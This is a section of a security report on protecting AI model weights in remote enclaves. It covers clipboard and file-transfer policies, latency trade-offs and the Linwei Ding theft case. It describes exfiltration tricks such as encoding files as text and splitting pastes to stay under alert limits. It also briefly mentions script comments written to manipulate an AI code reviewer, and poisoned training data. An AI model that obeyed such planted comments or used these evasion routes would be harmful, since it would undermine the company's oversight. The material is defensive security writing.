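| Session | What reaches the endpoint | Can the company block ordinary copying? | Other routes to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed desktop, with the notebook's browser inside it | Images | Yes, in the session settings | Shared drives, portal downloads, direct access to the notebook server |
| Notebook in the laptop's browser | Text, often whole files | No, if the researcher controls the browser | Downloads, direct requests to the server |
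| SSH program on the laptop | Characters | No, if the researcher controls the laptop | File copying, tunnels |
| Terminal in a Guacamole page | Images | Yes, in the gateway settings | File transfer, direct SSH |

A streamed desktop or a gateway terminal is the sensible default for work near protected weights. A notebook in a local browser suits smaller models whose code and results the company would allow on laptops anyway.

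Before researchers start work, someone should check that the session behaves as intended. The Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* is a good starting point because testers attempt each forbidden action and keep screenshots of many of the results. It also includes actions that should succeed. Without those, a tester might mistake a broken connection for a working security rule.

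The test below adapts that checklist to a weight enclave and adds several checks, including one for programs in a remote terminal that can write to the user's clipboard without anyone selecting text. Kolomolo's *jupyterlab_terminal_clipboard_extension* adds this function to JupyterLab for convenience. Testers should use invented text and files, never real weights, and repeat the test after every update to the gateway or desktop software. They should also try editing any connection settings stored on the laptop, since a researcher could do the same.

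| Channel to check | Where to test it | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Normal access | Approved endpoint | Login works, and copying works between programs inside the desktop |
| Clipboard | Approved endpoint, with its connection settings changed | Pasting fails in every direction that policy blocks |
| Clipboard writes by terminal programs | Terminal inside the session | The endpoint's clipboard doesn't change |
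| Page text | Approved endpoint, if the session opens in a browser | The find command can't find a word visible in the session |
| Files | Approved endpoint | Shared drives, portal downloads and direct file requests all fail |
| Direct connections | Approved endpoint, outside the session | SSH fails by name and by address, and the notebook server is unreachable |
| Unapproved access | Personal laptop on an unlisted network, then on an approved one, with valid credentials | Both connections fail |
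| Internet access | Browser and command line inside the session | Websites don't load and name lookups fail |
| Old sessions | Approved endpoint, after an administrator ends all sessions | The user has to log in again |

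## Keeping notebooks and editors fast enough to use

A streamed desktop can pass all these checks and still be too slow to work on. If a researcher has to wait after each press of an arrow key to see where her cursor went, she may start keeping and editing a copy of the script on her laptop, which is a workaround breach caused by a slow connection.

### Where the delay comes from

Each letter she types on a streamed desktop has to reach the remote machine and come back as an image, so the wait is the sum of these parts:

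*letter delay = input + round trip + application + image encoding + decoding + screen refresh*

Input is the time her laptop takes to register the keypress, and application is the time the editor takes to add the letter. The round trip is the time it takes to send the keystroke out and get the image back. The figures in this table are illustrative and are in milliseconds (ms).

| Part | Distant streamed desktop | Nearby streamed desktop | Notebook in the laptop's browser |
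|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Round trip | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Application | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Image encoding | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Decoding | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Screen refresh | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 116 | 51 | 28 |

The browser notebook is fastest because a researcher's laptop displays each letter as she types and waits for the server only when she runs code. This requires the text to be on her laptop, so the company can't stop her from copying it. With the distant desktop, the network takes more time than everything else combined, so a faster laptop or monitor would barely help.

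Measurements support several of these guesses. USB devices typically report to the computer between 125 and 1,000 times a second, which means a wait of up to 8 ms (Schmid, Röhr and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Small Latency Variations in 2D Target Selection Tasks*). A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can add as much as 17 ms, or about 8 ms on average. Schmid, Bierschneider and colleagues measured 20 ms for the whole path on a local computer by triggering a keyboard electronically and watching the monitor with a light sensor (2023, *Effects of Text Input Latency on Performance and Task Load*). They chose fast equipment and a fast text editor, so 28 ms seems about right for an ordinary laptop.

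Real round-trip times vary a lot with distance. Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Desktop Experience Estimator* gives an example of 30 ms to the nearest US region and 94 ms to the East US region. In *Remote access protocols for Desktop-as-a-Service solutions*, Magaña, Sesma and colleagues (2019) measured 53 ms between their university in Spain and an Amazon data centre in Ireland. If the other parts of the delay stayed the same, the letter delays would be 76, 140 and 99 ms respectively.

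### How delay affects typing and pointing

In the 2023 typing study, 31 people, mostly computer science students, worked with delays of 20 ms and 200 ms. When they copied a text, they took 291 ms per character with the shorter delay and 303 ms with the longer one, a difference small enough to be chance. When they had to remove 15 highlighted wrong characters using only the keyboard, the longer delay raised their time from 38.9 to 46.5 seconds, or about 20%, and roughly doubled their frustration scores.

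Schmid and colleagues attribute the difference to where people looked. Someone copying a text mostly watches the original or the keyboard, but someone correcting a text has to see where the cursor is before choosing the next key. Several participants overshot when they held down an arrow key. Editing code is closer to the correction task, since a researcher often moves the cursor to a bracket or changes one argument. But she also spends much of her time thinking, so a 20% slowdown in corrections would slow her programming by less than 20%. The study compared only two delays, so a company can't use it to find where between 20 and 200 ms the slowdown begins.

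Delay affects pointing more. In the 2026 study, 32 people clicked on circles with either 50 or 150 ms of added delay. They took an average of 0.66 seconds per target at 50 ms and 0.93 seconds at 150 ms. They missed stationary targets about 3% of the time at either delay, but their errors on moving targets rose from 13% to 23% with the longer delay. The study delayed the mouse pointer itself, but many remote-desktop programs draw the pointer on the user's own machine. A researcher using one of those would notice the delay mainly when dragging something or waiting for a menu to open, so the study probably overstates how much delay impairs ordinary clicking.

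The time lost is smaller than one might expect from these percentages. An extra 7.6 seconds over 15 corrections is about half a second each, so a researcher who made 500 such corrections a day would lose about four minutes. If she also made 2,000 clicks at the slower speed, she would lose another nine. A company could easily accept losing a quarter of an hour of her day to protect its weights. Her frustration is harder to measure, and it seems more likely than the lost time to make her move her work to an unprotected machine.

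People can tolerate much longer delays when their own typing appears at once. In *Are we collaborative yet?* (Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch, 2026), participants filled in a quiz alongside a simulated partner. They saw their own letters immediately, but the partner's edits arrived late. The quiz stayed usable with average delays of one and four seconds, became somewhat difficult at seven, and suffered badly at ten. Notebook work is a different task, but by analogy a researcher could probably accept a one-second wait for a cell's output more easily than a delay of a fifth of a second on every letter they type.

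### The limits that vendors publish

Remote desktop vendors publish limits on round-trip time, which a buyer could easily mistake for limits for comfortable use. In the table, PCoIP and DCV are protocols for streaming a desktop. The figures come from Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and HP's *What are the latency requirements for PCoIP?*

| Vendor and product | Round-trip time | Vendor's description |
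|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure Virtual Desktop | Up to 150 ms | Shouldn't affect work without rendering or video |
| | 150–200 ms | Should be fine for text |
| | Above 200 ms | May affect the user |
| AWS, WorkSpaces with PCoIP | Under 100 ms | Best performance |
| | 100–200 ms | Usable, but slower |
| | 200–375 ms | Degraded |
| | Above 375 ms | Session disconnects |
| AWS, WorkSpaces with DCV | Under 250 ms | Best performance |
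| | 250–400 ms | Usable, but degraded |
| HP, products using PCoIP | Up to 250 ms | Formally tested |

These limits cover only the network. The other parts in the worked example add 46 ms, so with a 150 ms round trip, a typed letter would take 196 ms to appear. That is almost exactly the delay in the typing study's slow condition, where people took 20% longer to correct a text. Microsoft's advice that text work should be fine at 150 to 200 ms is reasonable for copying out a document, but too generous for debugging a training script.

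AWS's limits for the two protocols differ more than researchers' needs do. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces Personal enhances PCoIP to DCV protocol migration* (2026) announced a guided way to move existing desktops to DCV. Switching would raise a company's limit for best performance from 100 to 250 ms, but its researchers would be no closer to their desktops. DCV may well cope better with a slow network, but it can't remove the delay the network adds to each image.

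HP says its 250 ms figure reflects what it tested and isn't a limit of the technology. People can notice a difference far below any of these figures. In the Microsoft forum post *Is 65 ms round trip latency ok?*, SeizeThaNight (2020) reported that a new deployment didn't feel as "snappy" as a local computer. By the formula above, that user waited about 111 ms for each letter, roughly four times as long as on the laptop in the example.

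### Which tasks suffer most

Davitt and colleagues calculate from an earlier study of 168,000 volunteers that an average person types a character about every 250 ms. At a delay of 116 ms, each letter appears well before the next keypress. Someone who types twice as fast presses a key every 125 ms, so each letter appears only just before the next keypress. In the 2023 study, the 20 people who noticed the added delay were faster typists on average than the 11 who didn't, although the groups were too small to prove a link. AI researchers who type quickly may therefore complain about a connection that hospital staff find acceptable.

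A researcher has to see a code completion before she can accept it, so she can't type ahead safely. The time the completion program takes adds to the desktop's delay. If the program takes 50 ms, she waits 166 ms in total on the distant desktop. In an enclave without internet access, the program has to run inside the protected network, and on a small shared machine it could easily become the largest part of the delay.

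When a log scrolls, nearly every line in the window changes. Magaña and colleagues recorded a user's actions and replayed them on different remote desktops. On Amazon's service, network traffic peaked at up to about 0.9 megabits a second when editing a document, but reached 8 when opening and scrolling through a PDF. Clicking on a line while new ones push it upwards is also something like clicking on the moving targets in the pointing study. A researcher can avoid both problems by pausing the log or filtering it to print only warnings.

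**Plots.** A still chart needs one burst of data and then almost nothing. Zooming or rotating it makes the remote machine send a new image for every step. Animation can also use a lot of bandwidth. Magaña and colleagues found that a university home page with moving banners kept their connection above 6 megabits a second, even though the image files were small. A live training dashboard with several moving curves could have the same effect, but refreshing it every ten seconds would usually be enough.

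A remote desktop can handle heavy graphics better than a laptop. In a 2017 experiment reported in *Evaluating virtual hosted desktops for graphics-intensive astronomy* (Meade and Fluke, 2018), 20 astronomers aligned two images and then rotated a three-dimensional block of telescope data. Each used one of two MacBooks and, in most cases, two remote desktops with graphics processors. They aligned the images equally well on all of them. In the rotation task, the laptops produced more frames per second at first but slowed more sharply as the processing got heavier, and the astronomers then gave the remote desktops higher scores.

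The newer MacBook scored highest on the standard benchmarks, but participants rated its performance lowest, apparently because its frame rate varied widely. The only complaint about network delay was that a window on the Amazon desktop trailed slightly behind the mouse when dragged. However, Meade and Fluke had chosen the nearest Amazon data centre, in Sydney, for participants in Melbourne. Their result is encouraging for an AI researcher exploring a large plot of a model's internal activity from a few hundred kilometres away, but it is little help to one on another continent.

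**Several monitors.** A 4K monitor has four times as many pixels as a full HD one, so three have twelve times as many. Microsoft warns that higher resolutions and frame rates both need more bandwidth. A still window uses little bandwidth on any monitor, but a log that fills a 4K screen sends far more data when it scrolls. In a weight enclave, that data also counts against any limit on outbound traffic. A sensible compromise is to use one large monitor for the remote desktop and a second, driven by the laptop itself, for public documentation.

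### Jitter and packet loss

Jitter is variation in delay from one moment to the next. Two connections can both average 70 ms while one stays between 65 and 75 ms and the other swings between 20 and 300 ms. The 2026 pointing study suggests that people handle small swings well. When the delay varied by up to 50 ms either way, the average time per stationary target rose from 0.77 to 0.81 seconds, with no clear effect on moving targets. Larger swings are worse, and Schmid and colleagues cite a study of a shooting game in which sudden jumps in delay harmed players more than a constant delay with a higher average.

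Packet loss often causes such jumps. Networks divide data into packets, and some never arrive. TCP, the most common delivery method, keeps the image intact by holding back everything behind a missing packet until a new copy arrives. That takes at least one more round trip, so a letter that normally appears after 116 ms would take at least 186 ms. UDP, a simpler method, doesn't make the receiver wait, so a desktop protocol that uses it can skip a lost piece and show a newer image.

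Microsoft's *Use RDP Multipath to improve connection reliability to Azure Virtual Desktop* recommends UDP for the best performance, with TCP as the fallback where a firewall blocks UDP. AWS advises users to look for outliers in repeated ping tests, which measure round-trip time, and to switch from Wi-Fi to a cable if the network is unstable. A cable is probably the only way to speed up a slow session without any loss of security.

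### Remedies and what they cost in security

Putting the virtual desktop closer to the researcher saves the most time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every 1,000 kilometres of cable adds about 10 ms to the round trip, and better equipment can't remove that delay. Universities can place desktops and computers together, close to their users, but an AI developer may have chosen a data centre far from its offices because electricity was cheap there.

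The company could run the desktop and its browser on a server near the office and keep the notebook server beside the weights. The researcher would see each letter about 51 ms after typing it and wait for the long trip to the notebook server only when she ran a cell. But the notebook's text would reach a second site, and the company would have to guard that site and the link to it.

A nearby desktop can still be slow if too many people share it. *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern* (2020) lists network delay and the overhead of sharing a machine among the main factors in remote-desktop performance. Henschel and colleagues report that Indiana University's servers comfortably handle 15 to 20 users each, with limits that stop any one user from using up a machine's memory. Adding servers means more machines to patch, but the extra work is modest.

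Some network advice conflicts with security more directly. Microsoft recommends the shortest path to the desktop and advises against using proxies or packet inspection on it. Microsoft's *RDP Shortpath for Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a direct UDP connection that shortens the round trip by removing relays. By default it can use any of more than 16,000 port numbers, so the firewall has to allow a much wider range of traffic. The company also can no longer use the relay to limit or cut off a session. In an enclave, it makes more sense to keep the relay and put it in the same building as the desktop, where it adds little distance. AWS also suggests excluding its desktop software from antivirus scans that interfere with it. Malware can hide in whatever is excluded, so administrators should keep the exclusions as narrow as possible.

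Compression that suits text keeps letters sharp and uses less data for photographs and video. PCoIP and several rival protocols adjust compression in this way. Heavy compression saves bandwidth but takes time and can blur small type. In Magaña and colleagues' tests, TeamViewer used little bandwidth for video but never reached "excellent" image quality, even for office work. Sharp text helps a thief slightly, because a screen-recording program can read it more reliably, but that risk is worth accepting because the researcher has to read the text too.

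Two other ways to save bandwidth are riskier. Magaña and colleagues found that the versions of RDP and Citrix's protocol they tested sent drawing commands instead of images where possible. A command to draw a line of text may contain the characters themselves, which would undo the main benefit of pixel streaming. Both protocols could also send a video file to the user's computer and play it there. An enclave should turn off both features, even if that slows the session.

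The researcher could also write code in her own editor, outside the enclave, and then submit it to the enclave. The editor would have a delay of 20 or 30 ms, and that part of the work wouldn't need a streamed desktop. This suits writing a long training script better than debugging. It also leaves the code, with any algorithmic insights in it, on her laptop. An attacker who controls the laptop could change the program before it reaches the enclave, so the enclave has to check what it receives. For code that the company would allow on laptops anyway, this is probably the best remedy.

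### How to tell whether it is fast enough

Averages hide the stalls that annoy people most. Suppose 90 of every 100 letters appear 60 ms after they are typed and the other ten take 400 ms. The average of 94 ms looks acceptable, but an average typist would hit a stall about every two and a half seconds. The 95th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 5% of letters exceed, is 400 ms. A company should track both the median and the 95th percentile for each office and each time of day.

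Ready-made logs don't measure the full wait between pressing a key and seeing the result. Microsoft's network log records the average round trip about every two minutes, which can hide a short stall. Its graphics log records the worst frame in a two-minute period, but only when quality has dropped, so Microsoft warns against using it as a baseline. Microsoft rates a frame delay under 150 ms as good and one over 300 ms as bad. That delay starts when the remote machine captures the image, so it leaves out the time the keystroke takes to reach the machine and the time the editor takes to process it. The light-sensor method from the typing study measures the whole wait, and a technician could repeat it in each office with cheap parts. An isolated enclave would need its own logging anyway.

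The company could time researchers on tasks to see whether the delay matters. They could fix a planted bug, find an error in a long log, and adjust a plot, first with their usual tools and then on the streamed desktop. Half of them should do it in the opposite order, because practice can outweigh the effect of delay. In the typing study, people took 51.3 seconds to correct a text at the start and 37.7 at the end, with no added delay either time. That improvement is larger than the 7.6 seconds that the slow condition added. If everyone tried the old system first, a slower replacement could appear faster. The company could also add delays of 50, 100 and 150 ms to a nearby desktop, which would help it set a limit based on its own staff and tasks instead of using a vendor's.

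Surveying users is also useful. *Implementing virtual desktops for clinical research at an academic health center* (Zai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical school that surveys new users after two weeks and all users every quarter. The reported complaints were about complicated security, file sharing and version control, and none mentioned delay. This is weak evidence that the desktops were fast, because Zai and colleagues published no delay measurements and many clinical researchers spend less of the day editing code than an AI researcher does. A survey for a weight enclave should ask directly whether typing lags and how often people now edit code somewhere else.

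## Setting what may be copied and pasted

A researcher who edits code outside the virtual desktop has to get it into the session, and pasting is the obvious way. Clipboard redirection carries different risks in each direction. Copying out of the session can leak code, results or passwords. Pasting into it can bring in unchecked code that runs with the researcher's own access, although the paste itself takes nothing out.

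### The Linwei Ding case

The criminal case *United States v. Linwei Ding* shows how much information can leave an AI developer as text. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from the company's network to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, so the case provides evidence about design knowledge but little about model weights.

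Copying between programs apparently played a large part. According to The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Ding copied data from Google source files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) attributes much the same account to prosecutors at the trial. The Justice Department's summary includes the upload but not the use of Notes, so that detail comes from press reports of what prosecutors said.

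Prosecutors presented the conversion as a way to hide the theft, and it might work because a program that checks for certain source files leaving the network can easily miss a PDF of somebody's notes. From ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to attach sensitivity labels to files, but these have the same problem because copied text usually loses its file's label. At ISL4 they add "file tainting", in which the operating system passes a file's mark on to whatever a program makes from it.

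In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he upheld the trade-secret convictions but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

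The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but it still removed two thousand pages, which should worry a security team. If a page holds 3,000 characters, that is about 6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte model. Someone could move those pages through an open clipboard in an afternoon. Retyping them at an average speed of four characters a second would take 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour days, though retyping the single most valuable page would take about 13 minutes.

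If Google had kept those documents on a streamed desktop with outbound copying turned off, Ding could not have pasted them into Notes on the laptop. But he could still have pasted them into a notes program on the remote desktop and made the same PDFs there. To keep the PDFs from leaving, Google would also have had to block the desktop's internet access and review any files sent out of it.

### Why many environments block only outbound copying

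SATRE requires operators to block copying out of the environment but allows them to let users paste text in. This is sensible in a health environment, because the patient records are already inside and pasting in a function doesn't remove any. Genes & Health's *How to get your data in*, a guide for users of a health research environment, suggests using the clipboard to bring in a function that is difficult to write. Retyping it from another screen would be slow and likely to introduce mistakes.

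Malicious code is less of a worry on a desktop without internet access, because it has no easy way to send data out. This protection is weaker in a weight enclave, where a hostile program could send weights out through the screen images. An attacker who controlled the laptop could deliver such a program through the inbound clipboard in a few kilobytes of code.

Pasting can also bypass other software controls. For Tier 3, Arenas and colleagues recommend that researchers install packages only from an approved list, but a researcher who can paste text can paste the source code of a small package that isn't on the list. Under the SL5 draft, AI accelerators run only signed programs, so the pasted code would not run on them. An inbound clipboard would then be useful mainly for settings and prompts.

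The inbound channel can expose the laptop as well. If the session reads the laptop's clipboard directly, a program on the remote desktop may be able to read whatever the researcher last copied, such as a bank password. A separate paste box avoids this because only the text she puts in the box reaches the remote desktop.

### The rules that operators have chosen

CSC, Finland's national computing centre for research, currently lets users copy text into its virtual desktop but not out of it. Users open a clipboard panel with a key combination and select text input, and CSC's *Working with your Desktop* notes that they have to do this again in every new session. This takes a few seconds, and it keeps the channel closed in sessions where nobody needs to paste.

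NHS England lets users of its Secure Data Environment paste in small amounts of code. According to its guidance, *Copy and pasting code into SDE*, pasting more than 1 KB, or around 1,000 characters, triggers an alert. The service team then asks what the code is for and may want evidence. A thousand characters is about 12 lines of 80 characters, or 25 lines of a more typical 40. Firefox and Safari users have to go through a paste box, while Chrome and Edge allow direct pasting once the user has given permission.

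| Operator or framework | Outbound copying | Inbound pasting | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATRE | No | Operators may allow text | None |
| CSC | No | Text, after the user turns it on | None stated |
| Genes & Health | No | Text | 10 kB limit |
| NHS England | Outputs need checking first | Small amounts of code | Alert above 1 KB |
| UVM | No | No | None needed |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, from ISL3 | Limited or blocked | Not covered | None |

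UVM is the strictest of these, because even a short script has to go through its file-transfer service. That removes the risk from pasted text, but it could lead impatient researchers to write code wherever the tools are better.

In the Turing Institute's design, anything a researcher wants to take out counts as a new "work package". The project's lead and the organisation that supplied the data must agree how sensitive it is before it leaves, although they can approve expected results in advance. If the clipboard allowed outbound copying, a researcher could bypass that decision without realising it.

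Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a clipboard control for algorithmic insights that starts at ISL3 and applies to endpoints and remote-access environments. The company limits or blocks screen capture, printing and clipboard exports to "unmanaged applications or devices", and it must explicitly authorise and monitor any exception. ISL2 has no such control, only a rule against sending sensitive insights over insecure channels, supported by training.

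This control is broader than SATRE's rule because it includes screenshots and printing, but it is also looser, since a company could read it as permission to copy text out to a managed laptop. Ding's MacBook belonged to Google, so whether the control would have stopped the alleged copying depends on whether Google counted Apple Notes as a managed application. For a weight enclave, SATRE's plain ban on outbound copying is easier to enforce and test.

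### Default settings

Guacamole lets users copy text out of the desktop until an operator turns that off, so a company can't assume that its software is safe by default. CSC's desktop uses Guacamole's clipboard panel, so its inbound-only rule depends on an operator having changed that setting. Upgrading the software or rebuilding the server could restore the default.

Administrators should explicitly set clipboard permissions on the server for copying both into and out of the virtual desktop, and test them after each change. They also need to know how widely a setting applies. In Amazon's Research and Engineering Studio, as Raman and colleagues explain, permissions set at the global level apply to every project. A ban works well at that level, but allowing the clipboard there for one team would allow it for every other team too.

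### What partial controls can catch

A company that doesn't want to block the clipboard entirely can restrict what passes through it. Each of the usual controls stops some kinds of copying and misses others.

| Control | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit per paste | Long documents in one go | A short secret, or a document in many pieces |
| Daily limit per person | Steady copying of a large collection | The most valuable page in it |
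| Text-only filter | Images, files and formatted content | Program code, and files rewritten as text |
| Log | Who copied what, and when | Nothing leaves unseen, but the log doesn't prevent it |
| Alert | Unusual copying, while people still remember it | Anything below the threshold |
| Full block | All ordinary copying | Retyping and photographs |

The text-only filter is the easiest to overrate, because standard methods can rewrite any file as letters and digits. This makes the file about a third longer, so a 10 kB paste can hold a 7.5 kB program. An archived NHS guide, *Using Databricks in the Data Access Environment*, shows ordinary users how to do something similar with data, by putting a table in a Python program as plain text and converting it back into a table. The filter is still worth having because it prevents accidents with files and removes the complicated image and document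 formats in which attackers often hide exploits.

Size limits work better against bulk copying. With a limit of 1 KB per paste, copying the 6 megabytes in the Ding example would take 6,000 pastes, or about 25 every working day for a year. Software can spot that pattern easily if it adds up each person's pastes, but not if it checks each paste separately, because each one is small and unremarkable.

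### An error message out

The researcher from the start of this report wants to send a colleague two lines, about 200 characters, containing a layer's name and two sizes. None of the operators in the table would let her paste them out directly. NHS England requires researchers to submit all outputs, including code, for checking before they download or share them. At CSC, only the project's manager can export data. Both processes seem too burdensome for two lines of text.

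The company could allow outbound text of up to 500 characters at a time, with a limit of 5 KB a day. This would protect the weights and the company's library, since copying a terabyte would take more than half a million years and copying two thousand pages would take 1,200 working days. But the company's best ideas could still leak, because 500 characters is enough for a formula or a list of training settings, and no filter can reliably distinguish a valuable formula from a harmless error. A log would record the leak only after it had happened.

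A full block has a gap too, because she can retype 200 characters in under a minute. It therefore does almost nothing against someone who has already decided to steal a short secret. But retyping makes her read each word, so she has a chance to notice the layer's name and leave it out. The block also prevents accidents, such as pasting a whole file when she meant to paste one line.

It would be better for the colleague to read the error inside the enclave. SATRE allows people on the same project to share services such as file storage and collaborative writing tools, and Arenas and colleagues recommend running code-hosting and writing tools inside the environment. With a chat program in the weight enclave, she could paste the full message to anyone else who has access, without any text crossing the boundary. If the only person who can fix the problem lacks access, she could instead describe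 the fault in general terms ("one layer has the wrong size") or ask for a release review.

Researchers also paste error messages into search engines and AI assistants. They could resolve some of these errors with an internal copy of the software's documentation, and more with a coding model running inside the enclave. Without these tools, researchers have a reason to retype error messages several times a day, and they will probably get careless about what they include.

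### A 40-line function in

Next she wants to paste in a 40-line function she wrote on her laptop. At 40 characters a line, it has about 1,600 characters. CSC would accept it once she had turned pasting on, and it is well under the limit at Genes & Health. At NHS England it would trigger an alert. If that alert applies only to single pastes, she could avoid it, perhaps unintentionally, by pasting the function in two halves.

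A 1 KB alert threshold would be hard to manage at an AI company. If 100 researchers each pasted five functions of this size a day, the security team would receive 500 alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 42 hours a day, the work of more than five full-time staff. Reviewers would soon start closing alerts without reading them. A health environment can use a low threshold if its users paste code less often.

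A weight enclave at SL3 or below could reasonably accept inbound text pastes of up to 10 kB (about 250 lines) and keep a full copy of each in a log that researchers can't edit. A program could scan the copies for known malicious code and for text that looks like an encoded file. People would review only the pastes the program flagged and anyone whose daily total was far above normal. Anything over 10 kB could go through the controlled file transfer.

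These checks would miss a carefully written attack. A state intelligence service could certainly hide a flaw in forty lines of code that neither a scanner nor a busy reviewer would notice. The company can limit the damage by running new code first on a machine without access to the weights. At SL5, where the draft requires testing and a signature for every program, the company should block all code from the inbound clipboard.

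A researcher might paste something other than what she saw. A web page can put different text on the clipboard from what a visitor selected, and some terminals run a pasted command as soon as they reach a line break. She can avoid both problems by pasting into a text editor first and reading the result. Administrators can encourage this but can't easily enforce it.

If an AI assistant on the laptop wrote the function, a larger leak may already have happened. The researcher had to explain the problem to get useful code, and may have retyped part of the protected program to do so. The inbound log would show only a harmless function. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that run elsewhere at ISL4 and above. A company that allows inbound pasting below that level should at least tell researchers what they may describe to such an assistant.

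### An access token in

An access token is a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service without a password. The researcher has one on her laptop and wants to paste it into a notebook so that the notebook can fetch data. The token is 60 characters long, so it passes every size limit and text filter in this section. This is the only one of the three requests that the company should refuse even if it trusts her completely.

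Once a researcher has copied a token, other programs on her laptop may be able to read it, and some operating systems can share the clipboard with her phone. If she pastes the token into a notebook cell and saves the file, the saved file will contain it. At CSC, for example, every member of a project can open the files on its shared storage volume, so a colleague could use a token left there and the service would record the activity under her name.

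Logging pastes makes inbound code safer but increases the risk from pasted credentials. A log that keeps the full text of each paste gradually accumulates working credentials, which makes it an attractive target. A filter can recognise some tokens, because many services start theirs with a fixed prefix, and reject the paste before logging it. The filter will miss tokens in unfamiliar formats, and it can't stop a researcher from typing a token by hand, which takes perhaps half a minute with care.

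The company can remove the need to paste tokens by giving the notebook its credentials another way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want API keys, a common kind of token, kept on servers or in secure vaults, never in code that runs on a user's device. For administrators at ISL3, they also want credentials that cover a specific task and expire automatically. A weight enclave could do the same for researchers. A researcher would ask for access to one dataset, the enclave's identity service would check that she is entitled to it, and the notebook would receive a one-hour credential that she never sees.

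This only works for services inside the protected network. If a researcher needs a token for an outside service, the administrators should first ask how the notebook will reach the service. The token would be useless in a properly isolated enclave. If the token works, the notebook has an outside connection, and someone could send far more data through it than through the clipboard.

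## Moving files in and out when direct transfer is blocked

A company that blocks direct file transfer has to provide a controlled way to move files, because the clipboard can't handle everything researchers need. A 300-line evaluation script has about 12,000 characters, which exceeds the 10 kB limit suggested for pasting, and a text-only clipboard can't carry a chart. Researchers also need to bring in software packages and take out logs and paper drafts.

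### What to switch off

Drive mapping makes a folder on the laptop appear inside the virtual desktop, so a researcher could drag a results file into it. USB redirection can do the same with a memory stick. Printing can also move files out, because a redirected printer sends the document to the laptop, which can save it as a PDF. Arenas and colleagues prohibit disk and device sharing from Tier 2 upward.

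Administrators also have to turn off downloads in the web portal that opens the session. They can leave downloads on in the virtual desktop's own browser, because it saves files to the remote machine.

Even when direct transfer is blocked, someone could plug in a USB device that poses as a keyboard and types text into the session. SATRE cites this as an example of a transfer that is difficult to control, and requires operators to prevent unauthorised transfers only "to a reasonable extent". Blocking keyboards would make the desktop useless, but an alert for typing faster than a person can manage would catch a careless attempt.

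| What researchers need to move | What replaces the direct transfer |
|---|---|
| Their own code | A staging area, then a code repository inside the enclave |
| Software packages | An internal copy of approved packages |
| Plots and result tables | An output volume and release review |
| Logs | A viewer inside the enclave, with release review for selected values |
| Paper drafts | A writing tool inside the enclave, with release review of the finished draft |

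### Bringing a script in

Suppose the researcher wants to run her evaluation script on a protected checkpoint. The transfer could go like this:

1. She gets temporary, write-only access to a staging area outside the enclave and uploads the script. Her access then ends, so she can't change the script during the checks.
2. Programs scan it for malware, check that its contents match its file type and run it on an isolated test machine.
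3. The project's lead approves it. For more sensitive projects, an independent referee must approve it too.
4. The system makes the script available inside the enclave as a read-only file, and she copies it into the project's code repository.
5. A log records the upload, the scan results, the approvals and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

The staging and approval steps follow Arenas and colleagues' design. The scans are among those that operators described for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study from two universities in Dundee. The researchers approached 73 operators, and 22 took part. The interviews lasted about two hours each and covered 19 providers, 16 of them in the UK. Participants spoke under a nondisclosure agreement, and the published answers are anonymous.

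Thiergart and colleagues want the staging area to be physically separate from internal systems. Anything the scanner flags goes into quarantine, where people review every item or a sample. The scanner also has to look for content that could manipulate an AI model, such as poisoned training examples. A comment in the researcher's script might try to persuade an AI code reviewer to approve the script. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so a clean scan shouldn't be enough to let code run beside the weights.

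Packages arrive too often for this process. Arenas and colleagues instead recommend mirrors, internal copies of public package libraries. At Tier 2, the mirror holds every public package and runs no more than six weeks behind the public version, though urgent security fixes arrive sooner. The delay gives other people time to discover a malicious update. At Tier 3, the mirror holds only approved packages. Operators choose these based on signs such as the size of the user community and how often the developers release updates. Those signs are less reassuring for a weight enclave, because a state could maintain a popular package for years before putting anything harmful in it.

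Some operators in the interview study warned that re-importing code after every small change takes a lot of time. The researcher can avoid this by importing her script once and editing it inside, if the rules allow it. At SL5, each new version would still need testing and a signature.

### Taking a chart out

Her script produces a chart comparing two checkpoints and a table of 40 scores, which she wants to show at a meeting outside the enclave.

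1. She saves both files to an output volume, a storage area reserved for results, along with the script that made them. When she submits them, the system locks all three files.
2. A program checks the files' sizes and types and converts the chart to a plain image, because a PDF chart can contain the data behind every point.
3. A reviewer examines the results and the script in a workspace that has no access to the weights.
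4. The reviewer decides how sensitive the results are and where they may go.
5. The system releases exactly the files that the reviewer saw, and keeps a copy of them with a record of the decision.

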